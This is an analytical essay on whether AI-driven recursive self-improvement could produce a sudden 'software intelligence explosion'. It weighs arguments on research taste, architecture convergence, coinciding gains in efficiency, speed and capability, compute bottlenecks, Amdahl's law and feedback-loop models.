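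*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same problems and general methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Some of their ideas matched no human paper. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated these unmatched ideas lowest, though they should have included some of the best if models were good at spotting what people had missed. The experts were judging research that nobody had carried out, and experts sometimes change their minds once they see results. Still, the ratings make it less likely that today's models are producing large numbers of good ideas that nobody tests.

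A model's skill at judging which ideas are promising matters far more for changes to how a leading model is trained, which are expensive to test, than in mathematics, where a company can run every idea through a checker. If a company has a million proposed changes and can afford to test a hundred, a model that chooses at random has a 0.01 per cent chance of picking any particular good one.

### Rival architectures

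Some sceptics think there is little left to find, and they point to the results of attempts to replace the Transformer. When processing each new word-fragment, a Transformer can use every earlier one, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Three well-known rivals, Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, instead read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation.

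These designs came from separate research groups and differ in many details. Yet at moderate sizes, and with similar data and compute, they predict text about as well as a Transformer does. A natural interpretation is that a language model's performance depends mostly on its data and compute. On this view, an AI that searched through a million more architectures would only find more that perform about equally well.

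The argument gives some reason to doubt that a new network design alone will make training a thousand times cheaper. Some parts of any text are also unpredictable, so no design can push prediction error below a certain level. But designs with the same average score can still differ on particular tasks. When Nvidia researchers compared models with 8 billion weights in 2024, pure Mamba models did worse than the Transformer on tasks that required copying from the input, while a hybrid with a few attention layers slightly outperformed it. The groups were also less independent than the comparison with digging suggests. They all measured their designs against the Transformer, and a group that built something much worse would probably not have promoted it.

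More importantly, the rival designs may share a limit of the whole approach. They all learn by predicting the next piece of human text, adjust their weights by the same basic procedure, and normally stop learning when training ends. We can therefore infer little from their similar results about a system that learns differently, as Byrnes believes the human cortex does.

Recent history supports this reply. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, the Transformer had several serious rivals and none had clearly beaten it. Large gains still came from a new training method that could be applied to the same kind of network. Someone who relied on the convergence argument might have concluded beforehand that such gains were over. People found this method, but the example shows that different architectures can score similarly while a large improvement remains undiscovered.

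### A decisive result

A company could test part of this question by training a model only on text written before 2015, giving it the computing power of the time, and asking it to build a better translation system. If the model arrived at something like the Transformer, that would confirm that a model can reach a major design from earlier work. The experiment would be hard to do cleanly, because a model trained on so little text would be weaker than today's, and the people running it would have to avoid giving hints.

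Failure to find a design, whether known or new, would prove little, since a slightly better model might succeed the following month. A success at the frontier would be much harder to dismiss. Agents would have to start from a leading company's best current method and propose a change that its researchers had not thought of or had already rejected. The company would then train a full-size model with that change. If the model matched the old one on every task with a tenth of the compute, and a second company got the same saving, language models would have found a much better design that human research had missed.

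## Whether efficiency, speed and capability would all have to leap at once

A much better design might improve only one thing. It could make AI cheaper to run but no more capable, or more capable but so expensive that a company could run only a few copies. Some people doubt a sudden jump to superintelligence because it seems to need large gains in efficiency, speed and capability together, which looks like an unlikely coincidence.

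Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A much more capable AI that is very expensive to run can exist in only a few copies, so it adds little to the total research effort.
2. An AI that is much cheaper to run but no more capable adds only more labour of a kind the company already has.
3. Progress stays gradual if each round of improvement takes a long time, however good the AI is.
4. A jump within weeks or months therefore needs large gains in capability, efficiency and speed, all within one short period.
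5. Three such gains are very unlikely to coincide.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and its premises come from people who disagree about the conclusion. The worry about inefficient AI comes from Forethought, which considered a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. The doubt about efficient but weak AI comes from Tadepalli, who questions whether any number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. The point about slow rounds follows from the growth equation, because a long first doubling delays even a process that accelerates.

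The premises about costly AI and cheap AI are in tension. If a crowd of ordinary researchers can't replace a brilliant one, then even a few copies of a brilliant AI are very valuable. If it can, then many cheap copies of an ordinary AI are very valuable. So at least one kind of gain matters by itself.

The closest published argument comes from Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on deep learning and graphics chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he calls a jump within days or hours possible but unlikely, and he puts a low probability on the combination of conditions it would need:

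- An AI of roughly human level gets hold of a very large share of the world's AI chips for at least a day.
- It has a huge design advantage over what other teams are already doing.
- Training spread across the whole planet works about as well as training in one place.
- Training an AI to human level takes no more than about 10^24 operations.

These conditions mostly concern access to chips, so they aren't the same as the three gains. They also aren't independent. An AI with a huge design advantage might need less computation to train as a result, and it might find a better way to train across distant data centres.

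### Independent gains and shared causes

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency, speed and capability each have a 10 per cent chance of a large gain in a given year. If the gains are independent, the chance of all three in that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The chance of all three in the same month of that year is about one in 125,000.

Now suppose that a single discovery would bring all three gains, and that it has a 5 per cent chance of being made that year. Each gain can also come from elsewhere, which keeps its overall chance at 10 per cent. The chance of getting all three that year is then just over 5 per cent, about fifty times as high as before. Requiring them to arrive in the same month, rather than the same year, would make little difference, because the discovery brings them all at once.

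| Chance of a discovery that brings all three gains | Chance of each gain | Chance of all three in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1 per cent chance that a single cause would produce leaps in efficiency, speed and capability is greater than the chance that three separate leaps would coincide. Multiplying three small probabilities is therefore a mistake unless there is reason to think the gains have separate causes. The gains could also be negatively correlated. If companies can get more capability only by giving up efficiency, the gains will coincide even less often than if they were independent.

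The calculation also wrongly treats each gain as lost if the others don't arrive in time, whereas real gains last. If three independent gains each have a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, there is about a 28 per cent chance that all three will have arrived within ten years. The last to arrive could then set off a sudden change. For example, a company might have a brilliant AI that it can afford to run in only ten copies, and then find a way to run it a thousand times more cheaply. The premise that all three gains must fall within one short period is wrong as it stands, because only the last one has to be sudden.

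### Trading one gain for another

There is good evidence that the gains compete with one another. When a company finds a way to save compute, it can run more copies of a model, let each copy reason for longer, or run a larger model. It can also make each copy faster, usually by having each chip serve fewer copies. But it can't use the same chips for all of these at once.

Take a company with enough chips for 10,000 copies of an AI, and suppose it finds a method that cuts the compute needed for each word a hundredfold:

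| How the company uses the saving | Copies | Reasoning per answer |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | 1,000,000 | as before |
| Longer reasoning | 10,000 | 100 times as much |
| Some of each | 100,000 | 10 times as much |

Longer reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers. OpenAI's graphs for o1, its first reasoning model, show that a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Without a more efficient method, a company running 10,000 copies would have had to cut them to 100 to get this improvement. More reinforcement learning also raised the score, but that curve was only half as steep on the graphs' logarithmic scale, so the same rise would take about 10,000 times as much of this training.

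GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of a capability gain without a matching gain in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scores come from the AECI index, whose numbers are similar to those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to show that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of his post, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), gives more of the figures.

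| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text noticeably better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The same effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

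A gain of 22 points equals more than a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best models since late 2024. But o3 usually reasons at length before it answers, so the gain also required more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies began to use much more compute for running models and for reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

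Epoch AI found this acceleration on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML continued on its earlier trend. That would be expected if some of the gain elsewhere came from spending more compute on each problem, though Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained for such conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier data.

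Once a company has a more capable model, it can work on getting the same capability from less compute. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. He thinks the main reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger, better one. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the compute needed for an answer takes a little over four years to undo. Capability has come first and efficiency has followed, which fits the sceptics' view that gains arrive one at a time.

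Progress in pretraining has followed yet another schedule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The loss has since begun to fall about seven times faster, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Both kinds of progress are therefore happening together in 2026, although gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes much of the faster fall to two years of research being included in one release.

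### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, is the best example of capability, training speed and efficiency improving together. Google DeepMind described it in a 2017 paper. After 36 hours of playing against itself, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to nil. The older program had trained for several months and played on 48 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Zero played on four.

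These gains partly shared a cause, because one design change made the program both more efficient and better at Go. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. DeepMind found that this change alone added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Some of the improvement came from the reduced computation of running one network instead of two, which left more time for searching ahead. The rest came from better judgement, because training on both jobs gave the network a more general representation of the board.

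But the comparison with the 2016 program leaves out an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, which was already beating the world's best players online early in 2017.

| Version | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

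Master already accounted for all of the saving in chips since 2016 and more than three-quarters of the gain in rating. It used the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. Learning without human games was a separate advance that added much less to the program's strength.

AlphaGo Zero's training was also fast but took a lot of computation. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would need more than twelve years to play them all, so DeepMind must have used about 1,500 machines at once. AlphaZero later trained with about 5,000 TPUs.

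Cannell argues that Go is a poor guide to general intelligence because its world is so simple that a tiny program can predict exactly how any move will change the board. Making a network larger therefore stops helping while it is still very small, and most of a network as large as the human cortex would be wasted on Go. The best network for Go is small and fast, so strength, speed and efficiency go together. The same reasoning doesn't apply to biology or business, where a larger model has more to learn.

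Some design changes have improved language models in more than one of these ways at once, though on a smaller scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek's chips were also less powerful. One reason for the savings was a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. This reduces computation both in training and in use. Another method reduced the memory the model needs for long texts. These changes made a strong model much cheaper, but did not make it far more capable than its rivals.

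### How large a saving would have to be

A single large enough discovery could cause a jump, because a company can divide the compute it saves among several uses. If the compute needed rises in proportion to the number of copies, their speed and the amount of reasoning, a tenfold saving divided equally multiplies each by only about 2.2. A tenfold gain in all three takes a thousandfold saving. On the o1 graph, ten times as much reasoning produced only about half of the climb from 20 to 80 per cent, so even a thousandfold saving divided this way might not change capability dramatically.

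Current rates of improvement give a sense of how far away that is, but estimates of them differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It begins with a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published an estimate of about sixfold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in early 2025. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated a rate between 16-fold and 60-fold.

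| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 1.7 years |

MIRI's figures are for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what an earlier model could do. Matching an earlier model is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train later models on output from earlier ones. At a rate of sixfold a year, a thousandfold gain in three months would require progress about fifteen times as fast as it is now. That is more than Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of an eightfold speed-up from full automation, but well within their range of 2 to 32.

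The size of individual efficiency gains matters as much as their average rate. Amodei wrote that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. These examples include large single discoveries, but none close to a thousandfold gain. Reaching that would take three of the 10-times improvements or ten of the 2-times improvements, if their effects multiplied.

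Byrnes doubts even these rates, because he thinks they mix together several different things. The tenfold gain he credits to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer works out at only about 30 per cent a year. To check his view, he looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, which is roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

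| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied together | 600 |

The individual factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he did not check them in detail. If they are roughly right, four separate kinds of work produced the saving over seven years, and none contributed more than a factor of eight, as one would expect if the saving had many separate causes. Some of these sources have firm limits. A company that uses 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by using them better, and no method can store a number in less than one bit.

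Many past algorithmic improvements also depended on scale, helping little in small training runs and more in larger ones. Byrnes gives a hypothetical case in which the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 because companies train larger models. A common way of measuring progress would count this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

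Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms could either strengthen or weaken the case for a software explosion. Their gains might shrink once the stock of chips stopped growing, which is one reason for the lower estimates of *r*. But companies now train at a very large scale, so a new algorithm of this kind could save them a lot of compute as soon as they used it. The DeepSeek example fits both readings, since Epoch AI notes that the methods that helped it most work best at scale.

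### How much room the brain leaves

Cannell gives a more basic reason to doubt a very large saving. Engineers in a young field can often improve everything at once, because early designs are poor in every respect. In a mature field they have to give up one thing to get another, as when a heavier car is safer but uses more fuel. A design is Pareto-optimal when improving one feature always makes another worse. If AI is close to that point, efficiency, speed and capability must trade off, but if it is still far away, a single discovery could improve all three.

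He thinks AI is already fairly close, and his main evidence is the brain. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on neural circuits and arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages. Human researchers have since arrived at much the same solution, large neural networks that learn from data. A design thousands of times better would have to lie in some isolated region of possible designs that evolution and researchers had both missed.

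Yudkowsky argued that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, so making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt for each operation. He considers that too little for ordinary, irreversible computing to be reliable. A reversible computer might work with that little energy, but it would probably have to be much larger, slower or more fragile.

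This is a good argument against a sudden leap in hardware, but it applies much less to software. A software explosion would run on chips that companies already own, and it doesn't require them to use less energy than neurons. The relevant question is how much more a better algorithm could get out of the same chip than today's learning algorithms do. Cannell estimates that training an AI to human level takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, so even his own estimate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. People learn from far less text than language models do, which also suggests some room for improvement.

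Cannell adds that any jump would require new training runs. He estimated in 2023 that all the world's high-end AI chips could perform about 10^26 operations a day. If human-level AI takes 10^26 operations to train and each further level takes ten times as many as the last, a week on all those chips would not quite be enough to train the next level. If human level takes only 10^24, he thought that three further levels might fit into a week, though the three runs add up to about eleven days. This limit is now much looser. The supply of computing power has recently doubled every seven months, and if it kept that pace throughout, it has grown about seventyfold since Cannell wrote. He foresaw this, but argued that a jump also becomes harder with each year that passes without one, because people with better AI tools are harder to outdo.

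### Whether speed is enough

A reader of Dearnaley's sceptical essay argued that speed alone could start a jump. Language models already produce text faster than people speak, and specialized chips could run them much faster. The reader imagined intelligent people who never die, think 10,000 times as fast as we do, copy themselves at will, and share everything they learn. They wouldn't need to be superintelligent at the start. In a few months they could discover designs that human researchers would otherwise not find until the distant future, and those designs could bring the gains in efficiency and capability.

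On this view, one gain leads to the next, which would explain why all three coincide. At 10,000 times human speed, a century of thinking takes less than four days. Dearnaley replied that no AI can be copied or sped up without limit, since it eventually runs short of resources and signals can't travel faster than light. He is right, but these limits are probably too remote to rule out what the reader described.

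A more practical difficulty is that the argument starts by assuming an enormous gain in speed. Forethought's estimate of ten words a second is only about four times the pace of ordinary speech. Davidson and Houlden imagined automated researchers who think thirty times as fast as people, and at that speed a century of thinking would still take more than three years. More speed also means less efficiency. Yudkowsky argued that because chips are so much faster than neurons, a builder who can run a billion operations in sequence each second should need fewer operations in total to create intelligence. Cannell answers that running operations in sequence wastes most of a modern chip. In one cycle, a large chip can perform either a single step of an ordinary program or tens of thousands of simple operations in parallel. Modern neural networks owe much of their success to working in parallel.

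Even so, this reply seriously weakens the coincidence argument, because one gain can cause the others if the work is mostly thinking. But a researcher who thinks 10,000 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

### Precursors and bottlenecks

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued since 2018 that people use improvements as they arrive. Before anyone builds an AI that does a job extremely well, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse, and companies will already be using it. This argument seriously weakens the idea that one last missing gain could set off a jump. If a brilliant AI could run in only ten copies, its owner would use them on the most valuable problems and spend heavily on making the AI cheaper to run. A thousandfold cut in its running cost would then probably come as a long series of smaller cuts. AlphaGo Master was a slightly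 weaker precursor to AlphaGo Zero, though it appeared only months earlier.

Byrnes answers that anyone who expects a long, smooth climb has to name the bottleneck that would keep it slow throughout. This is easy for language models, because their developers need enormous amounts of compute, carefully prepared data and thousands of person-years of research, none of which is likely to become abundant overnight. Byrnes argues that his hypothetical brain-like AI would not have these bottlenecks, and that researchers could test new versions of it far more quickly than they can test language models.

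That leaves the research itself, which Byrnes expects to be short because researchers soon get close to the limit of a new approach, a view he loosely associates with Christiano. Cannell sees the same pattern in video games, where each new generation of consoles allowed better software and programmers did not need decades to exploit the new hardware. Progress is smooth as long as nobody changes the approach, because researchers find most of the large savings quickly.

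Christiano's argument is therefore strong for language models but weaker for a different kind of AI. The strength of Byrnes's reply depends on how accurate his estimates are of how little compute and research that kind of AI would need.

### Which outcome needs the coincidence

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving system should either peter out or explode, so a gradual takeoff, rather than a sudden one, would require a coincidence.

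The growth equation partly supports him. Progress at a perfectly steady rate requires an exact balance, and any departure from it eventually produces acceleration or a slowdown, but this can take a long time. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and each doubling is 13 per cent shorter than the last, a thousandfold gain still takes almost three years. With weaker returns, it takes longer.

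A wide range of returns therefore leads to gradual improvement over the period that matters. Each doubling would have to take a third less time than the one before for ten doublings to fit into three times the length of the first. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each takes only about 3 per cent less. The probability they give to a jump comes from less typical cases, in which the feedback is much stronger or the first doubling is already very short.

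Neither kind of takeoff needs a remarkable coincidence, because one discovery could improve efficiency, speed and capability together, or one gain could lead to the others. But sceptics are still right that this discovery or first gain would have to be far larger than any single improvement in the history of language models. It would also have to shorten every slow step in AI research, including those that faster thinking and cheaper copies don't speed up.

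## Whether experiments and unautomated work would hold research back

Running experiments is one of those slow steps. Whether a human or an AI proposes a change to how a model learns, someone has to test it, which takes chips. A company that replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones would still have the same data centres, so each AI researcher would get a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each human had.

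Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments. AI agents that do research need chips too, so if the stock of chips is fixed, running more agents means running fewer experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Udinmwen reported that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

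### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe such limits with a production function, an equation that gives output from inputs. Let *L* be research labour, *E* the compute available for experiments, and *R* the amount of useful research. A common form, with equal weights for simplicity, is

*R* = (½ · *L*^ρ + ½ · *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If both inputs start at 1, *R* also starts at 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *R* can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times *E*. If σ is 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and no amount of extra labour can more than double the output.

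| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. In their basic calculation, labour and compute could easily replace each other. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with a company's largest models, labour could hardly replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

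Past data may never settle the matter. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so no company has ever had a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips. A curve with a ceiling can also closely resemble one without. With a thousand times the labour, Davidson and Houlden's equation, which has no ceiling, gives almost exactly the same result as the table does for a σ of 0.8. The two differ clearly only at a million times the labour, where the equation gives 63 and the table gives 14.

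An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would barely help, labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other.

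Forethought replies that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, *R* also doubles, whatever the value of σ.

Poor substitution would then limit the initial jump in speed without preventing later acceleration. Suppose σ is 0.5 and software efficiency has been doubling every six months. Unlimited AI labour could cut the next doubling to three months, but no further. If each later doubling took 13 per cent less time than the last, a thousandfold gain would still arrive in about 17 months, which is very fast but slower than foom.

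This reply is good if experiments get cheaper as quickly as AI labour does, but they may not. To find out whether a change works in its largest training run, a company may have to test it at, say, a tenth of that size. Companies tend to spend their savings on a more capable model, not a cheaper one, so the largest run still uses as many chips as before, and so does the test. AI researchers could make up for this by choosing their experiments better, but so far models are barely better than chance at judging which research ideas are promising.

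### The tasks that remain

Work that AI can't do also limits how fast research can go. By Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to adding agents, a project in which AI does 90 per cent of the work can go at most ten times as fast, even if people spend all the time they save on the remaining 10 per cent.

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. It grouped some tasks by how long they would take a person, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two of these groups. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to each row, generously assuming that the tasks agents complete take no time.

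| Research tasks | Completed without help | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 1.3 times |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.9 times |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 1.1 times |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 1.5 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 times |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.3 times |

When a job mixes these tasks, the one that agents speed up least limits how much faster the whole job goes. Suppose a researcher splits the week equally between monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves models. The two speed-ups average about 3, but the week's work would go only 2.1 times as fast, because most of the serving code still needs a person. Even if agents could do all the monitoring, the work would go only 2.7 times as fast.

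Even these speed-up estimates are probably too high. The percentages cover tasks that researchers handed to agents, and researchers presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail. People also have to check the results and clean up after failed attempts. OpenAI had already said in September that bottlenecks would probably keep its overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of agent activity.

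The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though, and under Amdahl's law most of the speed-up comes at the end. Automating 90 per cent of the work allows a tenfold gain, and automating 99 per cent a hundredfold one. A company could therefore see modest benefits for years and then a very large one as AI took over the last few tasks. Once AI can do everything, no unautomated work is left to slow it down, and the limit comes from experiments instead. Amdahl's law is therefore a good reason to expect the explosion to start later than agents' success on individual tasks suggests, but not to rule it out.

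### A model of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first appeared in July 2026, combines these limits in a series of simple models. Its central question is how much a small improvement in today's AI improves the next generation. The paper expresses the answer in elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

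The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI finds new algorithms 0.5 per cent faster. The loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Existing algorithms may also directly help researchers find new ones. If that adds 0.3, the total is 0.7. With a fixed stock of people and chips, progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so in this example it would slow down.

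Each model adds something to the loop:

| What the model includes | What it implies | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People improve algorithms, and each discovery affects how hard the next one is | No acceleration, if AI resembles farming or chip-making | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and in research effort |
| Capable AI also improves algorithms | Acceleration if the loops add up to more than 1 | How much each gain in capability adds to research productivity |
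| Research also needs people, experiments, data and compute | Acceleration may start and then fade | Spending on each input, and how well one can replace another |
| AI research needs narrower skills than the rest of the economy | AI may race ahead at AI research but not elsewhere | Gains on research tasks compared with gains in other work |
| AI can improve only some algorithms | A growth spurt that stalls | Which kinds of algorithm AI is improving |
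| AI earns money that pays for more chips and data | Acceleration is possible even if software alone is not enough | How much extra revenue or investment a better model brings |

The growth spurt follows the logic of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain. If training a model involves two necessary processes that each take half the compute, cutting one's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where tests take few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less with new network designs. A company could therefore see a burst of progress that ends when the easily tested parts have little room left for improvement.

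The loop through the economy is slower than the others because it depends on building data centres. It can also be interrupted by local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the loop's current strength. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives research a return of 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the loop to reach a strength of 1.

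The evidence so far points to a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and may not have made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent would have required a nearly tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the loop is getting stronger and could soon be strong enough to do so.

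The 15 per cent threshold is much less certain than it looks. They also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year. If research effort were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, especially since companies are giving much more compute to coding agents, and this would push the threshold back up. The calculation therefore can't show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

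Better data would help more than a better model of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of this data, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute.

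### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains that depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek's models to illustrate the problem. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Researchers discover it in 2020, when the largest runs take 10^22 operations, and companies then scale up a thousandfold. Anyone who measures the gain afterwards finds a factor of 4 and credits it all to better algorithms.

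During a software explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so a new design of this kind would stay near the small gain it had when it was discovered. Using the factor of 4 to estimate *r*, the returns to software research, would therefore give too high a value, which could predict an explosion when progress would fizzle out.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress over months rather than across a thousandfold increase in compute. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 ×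 10^25 operations to match that model, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

On these numbers, *r* falls by about a quarter, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. An estimate of 1.4 would become 1.1, still enough for acceleration, but an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is too low. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in *r*. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for ideas that depended on growing compute, so subtracting another quarter would partly count the same problem twice. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which they could do without revealing how their algorithms work.

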